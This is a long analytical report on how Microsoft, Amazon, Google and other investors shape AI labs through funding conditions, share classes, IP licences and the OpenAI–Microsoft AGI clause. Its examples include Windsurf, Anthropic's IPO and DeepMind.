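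Murati was repeating Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, and a chief executive might exaggerate an investor's demands to motivate the staff. Her testimony does not establish that the target was a written condition, but OpenAI's employees could change what they worked on without seeing a contract. The target was only 1 percent of the possible investment, so it made more sense as a test of whether OpenAI could sell anything than as a way for Microsoft to get its money back. By the time Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, ChatGPT's sudden popularity had given it much stronger evidence that OpenAI could sell a product.

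Earlier that month, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of January but could be flexible, and asked if Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was better, and the paid version launched on February 1. OpenAI had its own reason to hurry, because it didn't have enough capacity for everyone who wanted to use the free version. The texts show that Altman was prepared to let an investor influence the date, but not that Microsoft changed it.

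Anthropic's investors have attached explicit conditions to their money. In April 2026, Google promised $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, and by November another $20 billion was still available on conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a similar promise from the chip company AMD, which agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

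A lab can meet a revenue milestone with any product and any supplier's hardware. But a milestone that requires installing AMD's chips rewards Anthropic for choosing AMD, and Anthropic could miss it if AMD delivered late.

Anthropic's stock market listing weakened Google's and AMD's control over the money they had promised but not yet invested. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and it sold a further $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including about $10 billion to Google and $2.5 billion to AMD. Zinner explains that both purchases counted towards the companies' earlier promises, so Anthropic could request $12.5 billion less from them later. The purchases therefore brought in no extra money, but Anthropic no longer had to meet conditions to get it.

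Anthropic expected the two sales to raise about $117 billion after fees, more than ten times the $10 billion that Google could still withhold. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI hoped for an investment about three times the total Microsoft had previously agreed to put in. Staged funding gave Microsoft far more leverage then than it gives Google now, even though Google's conditions are in a contract and Microsoft's may not have been.

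### Anthropic's share classes

The share structure in Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 keeps its business partners from taking control. It has five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
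| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders' company can decide alone. The trustees appoint their own successors, so buying shares gives an investor no say in who the trustees are.

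Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, while the seven founders together owned 12.6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Each cloud company therefore has a larger claim on Anthropic's profits than all the founders combined. The exception for legally required votes is small. Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, generally lets the owners of a class of stock vote on charter changes that would make that class's rights worse.

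Voting shares would have given Amazon and Google little control. If all the Class N shares became Class A, the founders would still have 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the two companies would have about 7 percent each. The lack of votes could matter more later. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Non-voting stock makes it harder for the cloud companies to gain influence during that transition.

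Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote with its stake, but it can sell the stake to buyers who can. Those buyers have no reason to pay less for the shares, as they might if the shares stayed non-voting.

The structure protects Anthropic from its investors better than it protects the Trust from the founders. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. An investor that wanted to change Anthropic's policy would therefore have to persuade people inside the company rather than outvote the trustees.

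Amazon could own much more of Anthropic than it does. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in 2023 and 2024 Amazon bought notes it can convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year it bought them. At the $83 offer price, those shares were worth about 40 or 16 times the conversion price. Amazon has converted only some of the notes. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares it has received so far are non-voting, so full conversion would presumably give Amazon a much larger claim on profits but still no ordinary vote.

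Lichtenberg also reports that Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake is 12 percent or less, a limit Amazon chose not to waive for the listing. Amazon owns 14.6 percent in total, so the limit must be based on a different measure of its stake. Because Amazon can waive the limit, Anthropic cannot rely on it.

Google's contract sets a stricter limit, capping its ownership at 15 percent, according to court documents that Nolan describes. A cap like this could prevent a gradual takeover. That concern is plausible, since FTC staff found that at least some companies in their study had recognised that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner lab.

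The ceiling limits Google's ownership more than the amount it can invest. If Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing had taken it past a contractual threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest through a note, a debt Anthropic would have owed it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A lender has no vote either, but unlike a shareholder, it can usually demand repayment.

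Suppliers that own Anthropic shares also have rights under their contracts with the company. Zinner lists terms on when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it does not pay rent. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock in November. If Anthropic fell behind on its payments, Broadcom's rights as a supplier and lender would matter much more than its shares. Zinner adds that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. None of the listed rights resembles Microsoft's veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

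Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the companies' stakes create deep conflicts of interest. The stakes add to the conflict, but they also give Amazon and Google a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If they sold all their shares, they would lose that reason but still supply Anthropic's computing, sell its models and compete with it.

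## What may the investor do with the lab's technology?

Shares entitle a cloud company to part of a lab's profits, but it needs an IP licence to use the lab's models. Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had obtained rights to use OpenAI's IP but did not control OpenAI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's courtroom defense highlights Microsoft's deep stake in OpenAI* (2026). Those rights were central to Microsoft's decision to invest. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," Nadella told the court, GeekWire reported. He wanted Microsoft to have access to what the partnership produced while it kept building its own knowledge.

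The value of a licence depends heavily on which parts of the technology it covers:

| What the licence covers | What the investor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Run the model on its own servers |
| Architecture, the model's internal layout | Adapt the model to different chips, or build a new one with the same layout |
| Fine-tuning code | Train the finished model further for a particular job |
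| Training methods | Build the next model |
| Products | Sell the lab's applications, or put their features into its own |

A licence can also limit what the investor does with each part. A cloud company might be allowed to sell a model to its customers, for example, but not to use it to develop a competing model. The contract must also specify when the rights end and whether the lab may grant them to anyone else.

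An exclusive licence normally shuts out everyone except its holder, including the owner of the technology. Microsoft's licence was exclusive in a weaker sense, because OpenAI could still sell its own technology. Nadella said Microsoft had allowed this because it was integral to the non-profit's mission, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

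### Microsoft's licence before 2025

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, in 2019, came with a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said it needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison), with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. From the beginning, Microsoft's rights were therefore limited to technology short of AGI, although nobody knew when OpenAI would reach that point.

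Microsoft also could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. It could still build products with what it learned from OpenAI.

In 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Elon Musk tweeted that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Notes from an October 2020 meeting, which GeekWire found in court documents, show Microsoft executives discussing the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI. That perception overstated Microsoft's control, since it could not tell OpenAI what to develop next, but the licence did prevent competitors such as Amazon from licensing GPT-3.

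In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email described by GeekWire that he did not want OpenAI to do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers, whose machines could soon run the same programs as IBM's, and it did far better out of the PC than IBM did. An exclusive licence, or the ability to write an equally good operating system itself, would have protected IBM. Microsoft sought both kinds of protection from OpenAI.

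### The terms of October 2025 and April 2026

The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). For the two most recent agreements, the companies have announced only short summaries:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
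| Research IP | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive to Microsoft? | Yes, until AGI | No |

Accounts differ on when Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after AGI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) dates them to the 2023 deal. But OpenAI listed them among the changes made in October 2025, and Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony gives the same date.

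The October agreement also loosened the restriction on use. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to "compute thresholds", which appear to be limits on the size of the computing systems. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. A limit that high would not affect a Microsoft team adapting an OpenAI model for its office software, though it could affect a much larger effort to train a new model. The companies gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how soon Microsoft might reach the limit.

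In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license and access to intellectual property" across OpenAI's models and products. Two months later, OpenAI announced that the licence would become non-exclusive.

In the earlier bargaining example, a cloud provider gained both from having a licence and from preventing the lab from working with others. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models if the two companies fall out, but it has lost much of the advantage of exclusivity. OpenAI can now offer a similar licence to Amazon or Google, so it has a better alternative too. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. The fall is only a rough guide to what exclusivity was worth, because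 the companies changed the revenue share and OpenAI's cloud obligations in the same announcement.

The change also put Microsoft closer to the position Nadella had wanted to avoid, where its supplier can sell the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. Unlike IBM, though, Microsoft owns about 27 percent of the supplier and receives a share of its revenue.

### Why a finished model is not enough

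A model's weights contain little information about how engineers produced them. To train a successor, a team must decide which data to collect, what to discard and how to mix the rest. It must also predict from small experiments what will work at a much larger scale, rescue a training run when thousands of chips stop working together, and then teach the model which answers are good. Engineers who have only the weights would have to work most of this out again, including which approaches to abandon.

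A company with the weights, the inference code and the fine-tuning code has a product it can sell and adapt immediately, but that product loses value as other developers release better models. The training methods earn nothing by themselves, but they help a company build a better model. In a dispute, Microsoft would earn income from the weights while talks continued, and the methods would matter more if it decided to leave and develop a replacement.

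The October 2025 agreement separates research methods from models and products. OpenAI defines research IP as the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The definition excludes model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, asks whether Microsoft therefore has rights to both categories on different terms, which is the most natural reading. Microsoft's access to methods ends first, by the end of 2030 at the latest, while its access to models and products continues for two more years. OpenAI did not give a separate date for data-centre technology.

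Surprisingly, research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. OpenAI did not explain why, but it makes sense to treat them differently from a model it sells. A lab can use an internal model to write training examples for the next model, grade that model's answers, or help engineers program and run experiments. Because such a model helps the lab make other models, giving it to another developer would reveal much more than sharing a product that anyone can already rent.

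The classification could matter a great deal after the research rights expire. Until then, Microsoft has rights to models that OpenAI has not released. Afterwards, OpenAI could keep its most capable model for its own researchers, and Microsoft would have a claim only to the weaker models that OpenAI released. This gives OpenAI a reason to hold back a model it might otherwise have sold, though it would lose the revenue.

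The published wording is unclear about the weights of OpenAI's internal models. Research IP includes internal models but excludes model weights, and a model can't run without its weights. The exclusion probably covers only the weights of models that OpenAI releases, since otherwise there would be little point in mentioning internal models. But if Microsoft's lawyers read it as covering internal models too, Microsoft could claim those models' weights through 2032.

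### Learning from people and outputs

An expiry date works better for files than for knowledge, because Microsoft could delete a document in 2030 but its engineers would still remember what they had learned from it. In at least one partnership in the FTC study, a company could place employees inside its partner, where they might spend most of their time, join the partner's teams and develop products with them.

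Microsoft had such a right at OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, it could place 20 full-time employees there, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. At a lab with 4,000 staff, that would be 400 people. Luciano-Adams also gives the figure of 20, for the first three years, but describes the later ratio as one in ten engineers, which would be far fewer people. Neither account establishes how many people Microsoft actually sent. Microsoft would learn little from this right if it left most of the places empty or filled them with sales staff.

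The FTC study describes what cloud companies hoped to learn from the labs. Internal documents indicated that the partnerships would give the companies direct access to the specifications of leading models and to the labs' methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, a provider's list of possible collaborations included "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and largest stage of training. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning, model training and new architectures.

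One provider worried that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop important IP. With a partner, it could "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". Engineers acquire such skills by working beside people who already have them, and no list of licensed files would fully capture them. A company in the study also described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" the labs' research. Labs benefited too, since cloud engineers helped them with server failures and other technical problems. At least one lab also sought training data from its partner's products.

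A cloud provider can also learn from a model without seeing its weights or meeting its developers. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This technique, called distillation, can transfer much of the original model's skill at the tasks the questions cover. FTC staff found that at least one provider had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The provider expected this to speed up its development and help it judge how much high-quality training data was worth. Another provider was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

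These are plans, and the study does not measure how much any provider's models improved. Distillation is also a limited route to independence, because it helps a weaker developer catch up with an existing model but reveals much less about how the lab will make a better one.

Staff blacked out the names in most of these passages. Nadella's testimony confirms that Microsoft could place employees at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was the company that called such employees the "primary vehicle" for passing on know-how, or the provider that planned to train on its partner's outputs.

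### The failed purchase of Windsurf

A broad licence can restrict what a lab does even when the investor never uses it. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI software for writing code, for $3 billion. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a competing product built on OpenAI's technology. The technology writer M.G. Siegler explains that OpenAI did not need Microsoft's permission to buy a company, but that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's IP apparently extended to IP that OpenAI acquired. If the sale went through, Microsoft could therefore gain rights to Windsurf's technology.

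Windsurf's executives objected to this, according to *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. OpenAI asked Microsoft for an exception like the one it had received when it bought io, designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up. Microsoft had granted that exception because it had no plans to make AI devices for consumers, but it refused one for Windsurf.

The delay in its sale to OpenAI hurt Windsurf. During the negotiations, Anthropic was reluctant to give Windsurf access to its latest models. In July, Windsurf's exclusive negotiating period with OpenAI ended. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of employees. Google paid about $2.4 billion for them and for licensing rights, but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets,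 Talent* (2025). Because Google's licence was non-exclusive, Windsurf still had something to sell, and three days later another AI coding company, Cognition, announced that it had bought the rest of the business.

Suppose Windsurf's technology was worth $3 billion to OpenAI if Microsoft couldn't use it, but only $2 billion if Copilot could soon offer the same features. If Windsurf could get $2.4 billion elsewhere, the purchase would not be worthwhile for OpenAI without an exception to Microsoft's licence. With an exception, the deal would create a gain of $600 million, and OpenAI could offer Microsoft part of that for its consent. But if Microsoft expected a stronger OpenAI coding product to cost Copilot more than $600 million, no payment could satisfy both companies. Microsoft's licence would then work like a veto over the purchase, although Microsoft had never negotiated a right to approve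 OpenAI's acquisitions.

The two companies were also negotiating over matters worth far more than Windsurf. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, and Siegler suspects that Microsoft refused partly to gain leverage in the talks. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* describes reports that OpenAI's executives had considered accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour, and that Microsoft had considered pausing the negotiations. Access to Windsurf's IP was reportedly one of the points in dispute. Even if refusing gave Microsoft leverage, it got no rights to Windsurf's technology, and the start-up's leaders went to work for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors in AI.

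The evidence that the licence ended the deal is good but incomplete. Nusca (2025), in *Google beats OpenAI to the Windsurf punch*, reports that OpenAI confirmed only that the exclusive negotiating period had expired. The expiry explains when Windsurf became free to leave, but not why OpenAI had failed to close the deal in two months. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* gives Microsoft's claim to the IP as part of the reason. Windsurf may also have preferred Google's offer on its merits.

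Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy another hardware company like io without asking for an exception, as long as the technology is for OpenAI's own consumer devices, but the companies announced no such exclusion for software that OpenAI acquires. The end of exclusivity in April 2026 would not have reassured Windsurf, because its executives were worried about Microsoft having the technology, whether or not other companies could get it too. A start-up that competes with Microsoft may therefore have the same objection to selling to OpenAI until the licence ends.

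### What Amazon and Google may do with Claude

Much less is public about the rights that Amazon and Google have to Anthropic's technology. Both companies sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms, and Amazon has reportedly used it in its Alexa voice assistant. Amazon also works with Anthropic on the design of its Trainium chips, so its engineers learn what Anthropic's models need from the hardware. None of this requires a licence as broad as Microsoft's. A cloud company can sell a model's answers, and even store the weights on its servers, without any right to modify the model or learn how the lab trained it.

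The FTC study suggests that Amazon, Google or both had something more, though staff did not identify which. It found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the lab's core technologies, such as models, training methods or source code, and that in certain cases the provider could test or commercialise them. Two of the study's three partnerships were Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, so at least one of those two must have included this access. One provider also planned to train on its partner's outputs and a different one wanted its partner's data, so at least one of these providers was Amazon or Google.

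This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "access to some core technologies" could mean early versions of Claude for testing or detailed training methods. The documents are also older than Anthropic's largest agreements with both companies.

Anthropic's stock market listing made more of its contracts public. The company filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) leads with terms about money and votes. US securities rules allow a company to black out confidential terms in such exhibits if they are not material to investors. The absence of a licence term would therefore be weak evidence that Amazon or Google has no right to use Anthropic's technology.

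## What happened to the clause about AGI?

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI, so Microsoft would have had no right to AGI if OpenAI had built it. This limit became known as the AGI clause. Its purpose was to keep a company that answers to shareholders from controlling a technology that OpenAI expected to affect everyone.

OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should control AGI well before Microsoft invested. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the structure they were discussing could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. They also said they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind lab. A year later, OpenAI told investors in a term sheet that the directors owed their duties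 only to the non-profit. It advised investors to think of their money almost as a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

### What the contracts reportedly required

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same wording as in OpenAI's public charter. The definition is the best-documented part of the clause because *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract itself.

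In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that its non-profit's board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had "attained AGI". It said the resulting system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

Microsoft could have had a voice in any decision to declare AGI. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that, according to Brockman, Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the non-profit's board but had not taken it. A Microsoft director could have argued against a declaration beforehand, but could not have outvoted the other directors.

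Brockman also told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. By his account, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous model without calling it AGI. Brockman was answering a journalist's questions by email, so the contract may have given OpenAI less freedom than he described.

The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 article by The Information, which reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Information cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Readers can't check the figure against the 2019 contract,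 which the companies signed four years before they reportedly added the test.

A profit test is easier to apply than a comparison with human workers, but it measures earnings rather than capability. A lab could build a system capable of designing weapons long before it earned $100 billion, or earn $100 billion over many years from software that nobody would call AGI. The test does protect the investors' return, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was due. Willison recalls a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine that is close to the reported contract: OpenAI builds a superintelligence, writes its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye".

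The target may also have been moving, because a threshold tied to the investors' caps would have risen along with Microsoft's.

The Information also reported, according to The Decoder, that Microsoft would get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This claim comes from a single unnamed source, but it fits the account that dates Microsoft's post-AGI rights to 2023 rather than 2025. Which date is right might not have mattered much in practice. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it was unlikely to pass the test by 2030 if the test required actual profits. If the test required only the ability to make them, the companies could have argued about a forecast.

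### Would the clause have kept AGI with the non-profit?

In a May 2023 text message, Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The clause was OpenAI's most direct answer to that worry, but it would have worked only if four things were true:

1. The board could tell when OpenAI had built AGI.
2. The board would be willing to declare it.
3. The declaration would survive a challenge in court.
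4. OpenAI could keep operating without Microsoft's support.

The 2019 definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether a system is AGI. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the system might have to outperform an average worker or an expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI outperforms people at 90 percent of desk work and no physical work, and that desk work accounts for 60 percent of wages but 45 percent of hours. The AI then outperforms people at most work measured by wages (54 percent), but not measured by hours (about 40 percent).

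Gradual progress makes this worse. If each model is only slightly better than the last, Microsoft would keep its rights to the last model before the AGI threshold and lose rights to the first one after it, although the two might be almost equally powerful. The clause was best suited to a sudden breakthrough that everyone would recognise.

OpenAI's directors had some legal protection if they wanted to declare that the company had reached AGI. They owed their duties to the non-profit, so investors would have found it hard to complain that they had neglected profits. But a declaration would have antagonised Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing, and it might have reduced the value of employees' shares. A board considering a declaration in 2024 would also have remembered how quickly the previous board lost its fight over Altman's dismissal.

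There was also the opposite risk, that the board might declare AGI for commercial reasons when the models posed no special danger. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, since this would give it back control of its own technology. Microsoft would have lost the technology in that case too, but OpenAI could then have sold it to somebody else.

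In court, OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft had agreed to let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached. But courts usually expect a party with such discretion to use it honestly, so any message in which an executive treated AGI as a way out of the contract would have helped Microsoft. A $100 billion threshold would have helped it more, because a judge could check that against financial accounts without having to define general intelligence. Even if OpenAI had eventually won, Microsoft might have kept using the disputed model for a year or more while the case went on.

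Musk's lawsuit produced no guidance on what would count as AGI. The court was deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so it didn't need to settle that question. According to The Information, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was probably the clause's greatest weakness. Until January 2025, Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud. If OpenAI had declared AGI before then, it would have had to ask Microsoft for servers to run a system that Microsoft was no longer allowed to use. Microsoft could have honoured its existing commitments and refused to supply anything more.

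Microsoft was also vulnerable. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Losing access to future models would have badly hurt Microsoft, which had diverted computing from its own AI teams. But it could have kept selling OpenAI's earlier models while it looked for a replacement, whereas OpenAI could not have run its models for users without servers.

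The clause gave the non-profit a legal right that it would have struggled to use. Using it would have become easier as OpenAI found other suppliers and investors, but by then the companies were negotiating over whether to keep the clause.

### The clause as a threat

OpenAI did not need to declare AGI to benefit from the clause. In the earlier bargaining example, a cloud provider with a licence could earn 40 if talks failed, compared with 10 without one, and it received 60 of the 100 that the two companies could make together. Suppose the provider now thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the lab will declare AGI and have the declaration upheld. The provider can then expect an average of 32.5 if talks fail, so its share of the 100 falls to 56.25 and the lab's rises by 3.75.

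Some OpenAI executives came to see the clause as a path to a better contract, according to a person familiar with the negotiations. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* describes second-hand claims that OpenAI was planning to declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The agent alone would not have met the 2019 definition, let alone the profit test, because programming is a small part of economically valuable work. But the plan could still have worked as a threat if it made Microsoft's lawyers unsure of winning.

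Microsoft's veto over the restructuring put as much as $10 billion of funding at risk, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. That made it a stronger threat than a declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The veto would take effect as soon as Microsoft refused to sign, while a declaration would have started a dispute that could outlast OpenAI's deadline. OpenAI could hardly risk that dispute while it was asking Microsoft to approve the restructuring.

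Using the clause in this way also put its original purpose at risk. The clause was meant to benefit the public, but the public was not a party to the contract, so OpenAI and Microsoft could change the clause if they both agreed. If OpenAI gave it up in return for cheaper computing or permission to restructure, the company would gain, but the non-profit would lose its right to keep AGI from Microsoft.

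### The panel and the fixed dates

In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from the board. OpenAI would still make the declaration of AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they would have. As described, the panel could not act on its own if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

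A court would probably have trusted a panel's finding more than a decision by directors whose company stood to gain from it. The panel therefore made a declaration of AGI easier to enforce, but a declaration mattered much less now that Microsoft's licence covered AGI too. OpenAI attached the condition "with appropriate safety guardrails" to the post-AGI rights, without defining the guardrails or saying who would judge whether they were appropriate. Nothing else in the announced terms preserves the idea that AGI should be treated differently because it might be dangerous.

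A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods, and the revenue share. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain billions of dollars from a declaration, and Microsoft had equally good reasons to hope the experts would be slow to verify one.

In February 2026, when Amazon became a partner of OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they announced an amended agreement that made OpenAI's revenue share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

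The effect of these changes is easiest to see with an example. Suppose OpenAI declares AGI in early 2028, and the panel, if there is one, agrees:

| | Original design, as OpenAI described it | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Microsoft use the AGI model? | No | Yes, through 2032 | Apparently yes, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Does not cover AGI | Ends in 2028 | Ended in 2026 |
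| Microsoft's access to research methods | Does not cover AGI | Ends in 2028 | Ends in 2028 or 2030, depending on unpublished terms |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | AGI is outside the commercial terms | End once the panel agrees, though OpenAI may still owe earlier amounts | Continue through 2030 or until they reach the limit |

Many observers concluded in April that the clause had ended. Willison qualified that conclusion with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase about technology progress an "apparent reference" to the clause. Both were right to hedge, because OpenAI's April announcement did not mention AGI, the panel or research IP. The end of the clause is an inference from what the companies changed.

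The inference is strong for the parts worth the most money, because a finding by the panel could no longer affect the revenue share or Microsoft's exclusivity.

The panel may still have one job, ending Microsoft's rights to research IP before 2030. The companies described the April agreement as an amendment, which normally leaves unchanged terms in place. If they kept this term, a verified declaration in early 2028 would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods and internal-use models almost three years early. If they removed it while simplifying the contract, the panel has no publicly known decisions left to make.

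Microsoft might gain something from a declaration of AGI as well as lose something. If the October compute thresholds also survived, the declaration would lift them, and Microsoft could build larger systems with the weights and architecture it still had. If the panel agreed with the declaration, Microsoft would lose access to the newest research methods.

Fixed dates are much easier to plan around than AGI. Microsoft knows how long it can build products on OpenAI's models, and neither company has to persuade a judge about whether a machine is generally intelligent. But the dates don't depend on how dangerous the technology is. The licence will apparently cover AGI if OpenAI builds it in 2031, but will have expired by 2033. The non-profit can still try to influence what happens through its control of OpenAI's board, for example by delaying a release, but it can no longer rely on a contract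 term that denies Microsoft access to AGI.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind sought a broader protection than the AGI clause. After Google bought the London lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. One of the founders' ideas was a legal form normally used by non-profits. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Google had ended the talks.

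DeepMind's position differed from OpenAI's mainly in timing. OpenAI set its limit on Microsoft's rights before it took Microsoft's first billion dollars, when it could still have looked for another investor. DeepMind sought independence from a company that already owned it. If the talks failed, Google would keep the lab, its technology and the right to appoint its managers, so it had little reason to agree. DeepMind's researchers could threaten to resign, but they could not take the lab's computers or code with them.

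OpenAI started from a stronger position than DeepMind, which let it keep the right to exclude Microsoft from AGI for several years, until it needed Microsoft's approval for something else. DeepMind never obtained a comparable right against Google.

Independence for DeepMind might not have reassured OpenAI's founders either. In their 2017 emails, they expressed a fear of Hassabis, not of Google's shareholders, and a lab outside Google's control could have left him with more power. Much would have depended on who sat on the new organisation's board. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, without needing any outside board's permission.

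## How did exclusive cloud supply bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's right to keep AGI from Microsoft was weak partly because, until January 2025, OpenAI had promised to rent all its computing from Microsoft. News reports often call this promise "exclusivity", but they use the same word for other promises that restrict a lab in quite different ways:

| Promise | What the lab gives up | What it can still do | What the provider typically gives |
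|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply | Renting compute from anyone else | Sell its models through other companies, unless another clause forbids it | Investment, and servers built around the lab's needs |
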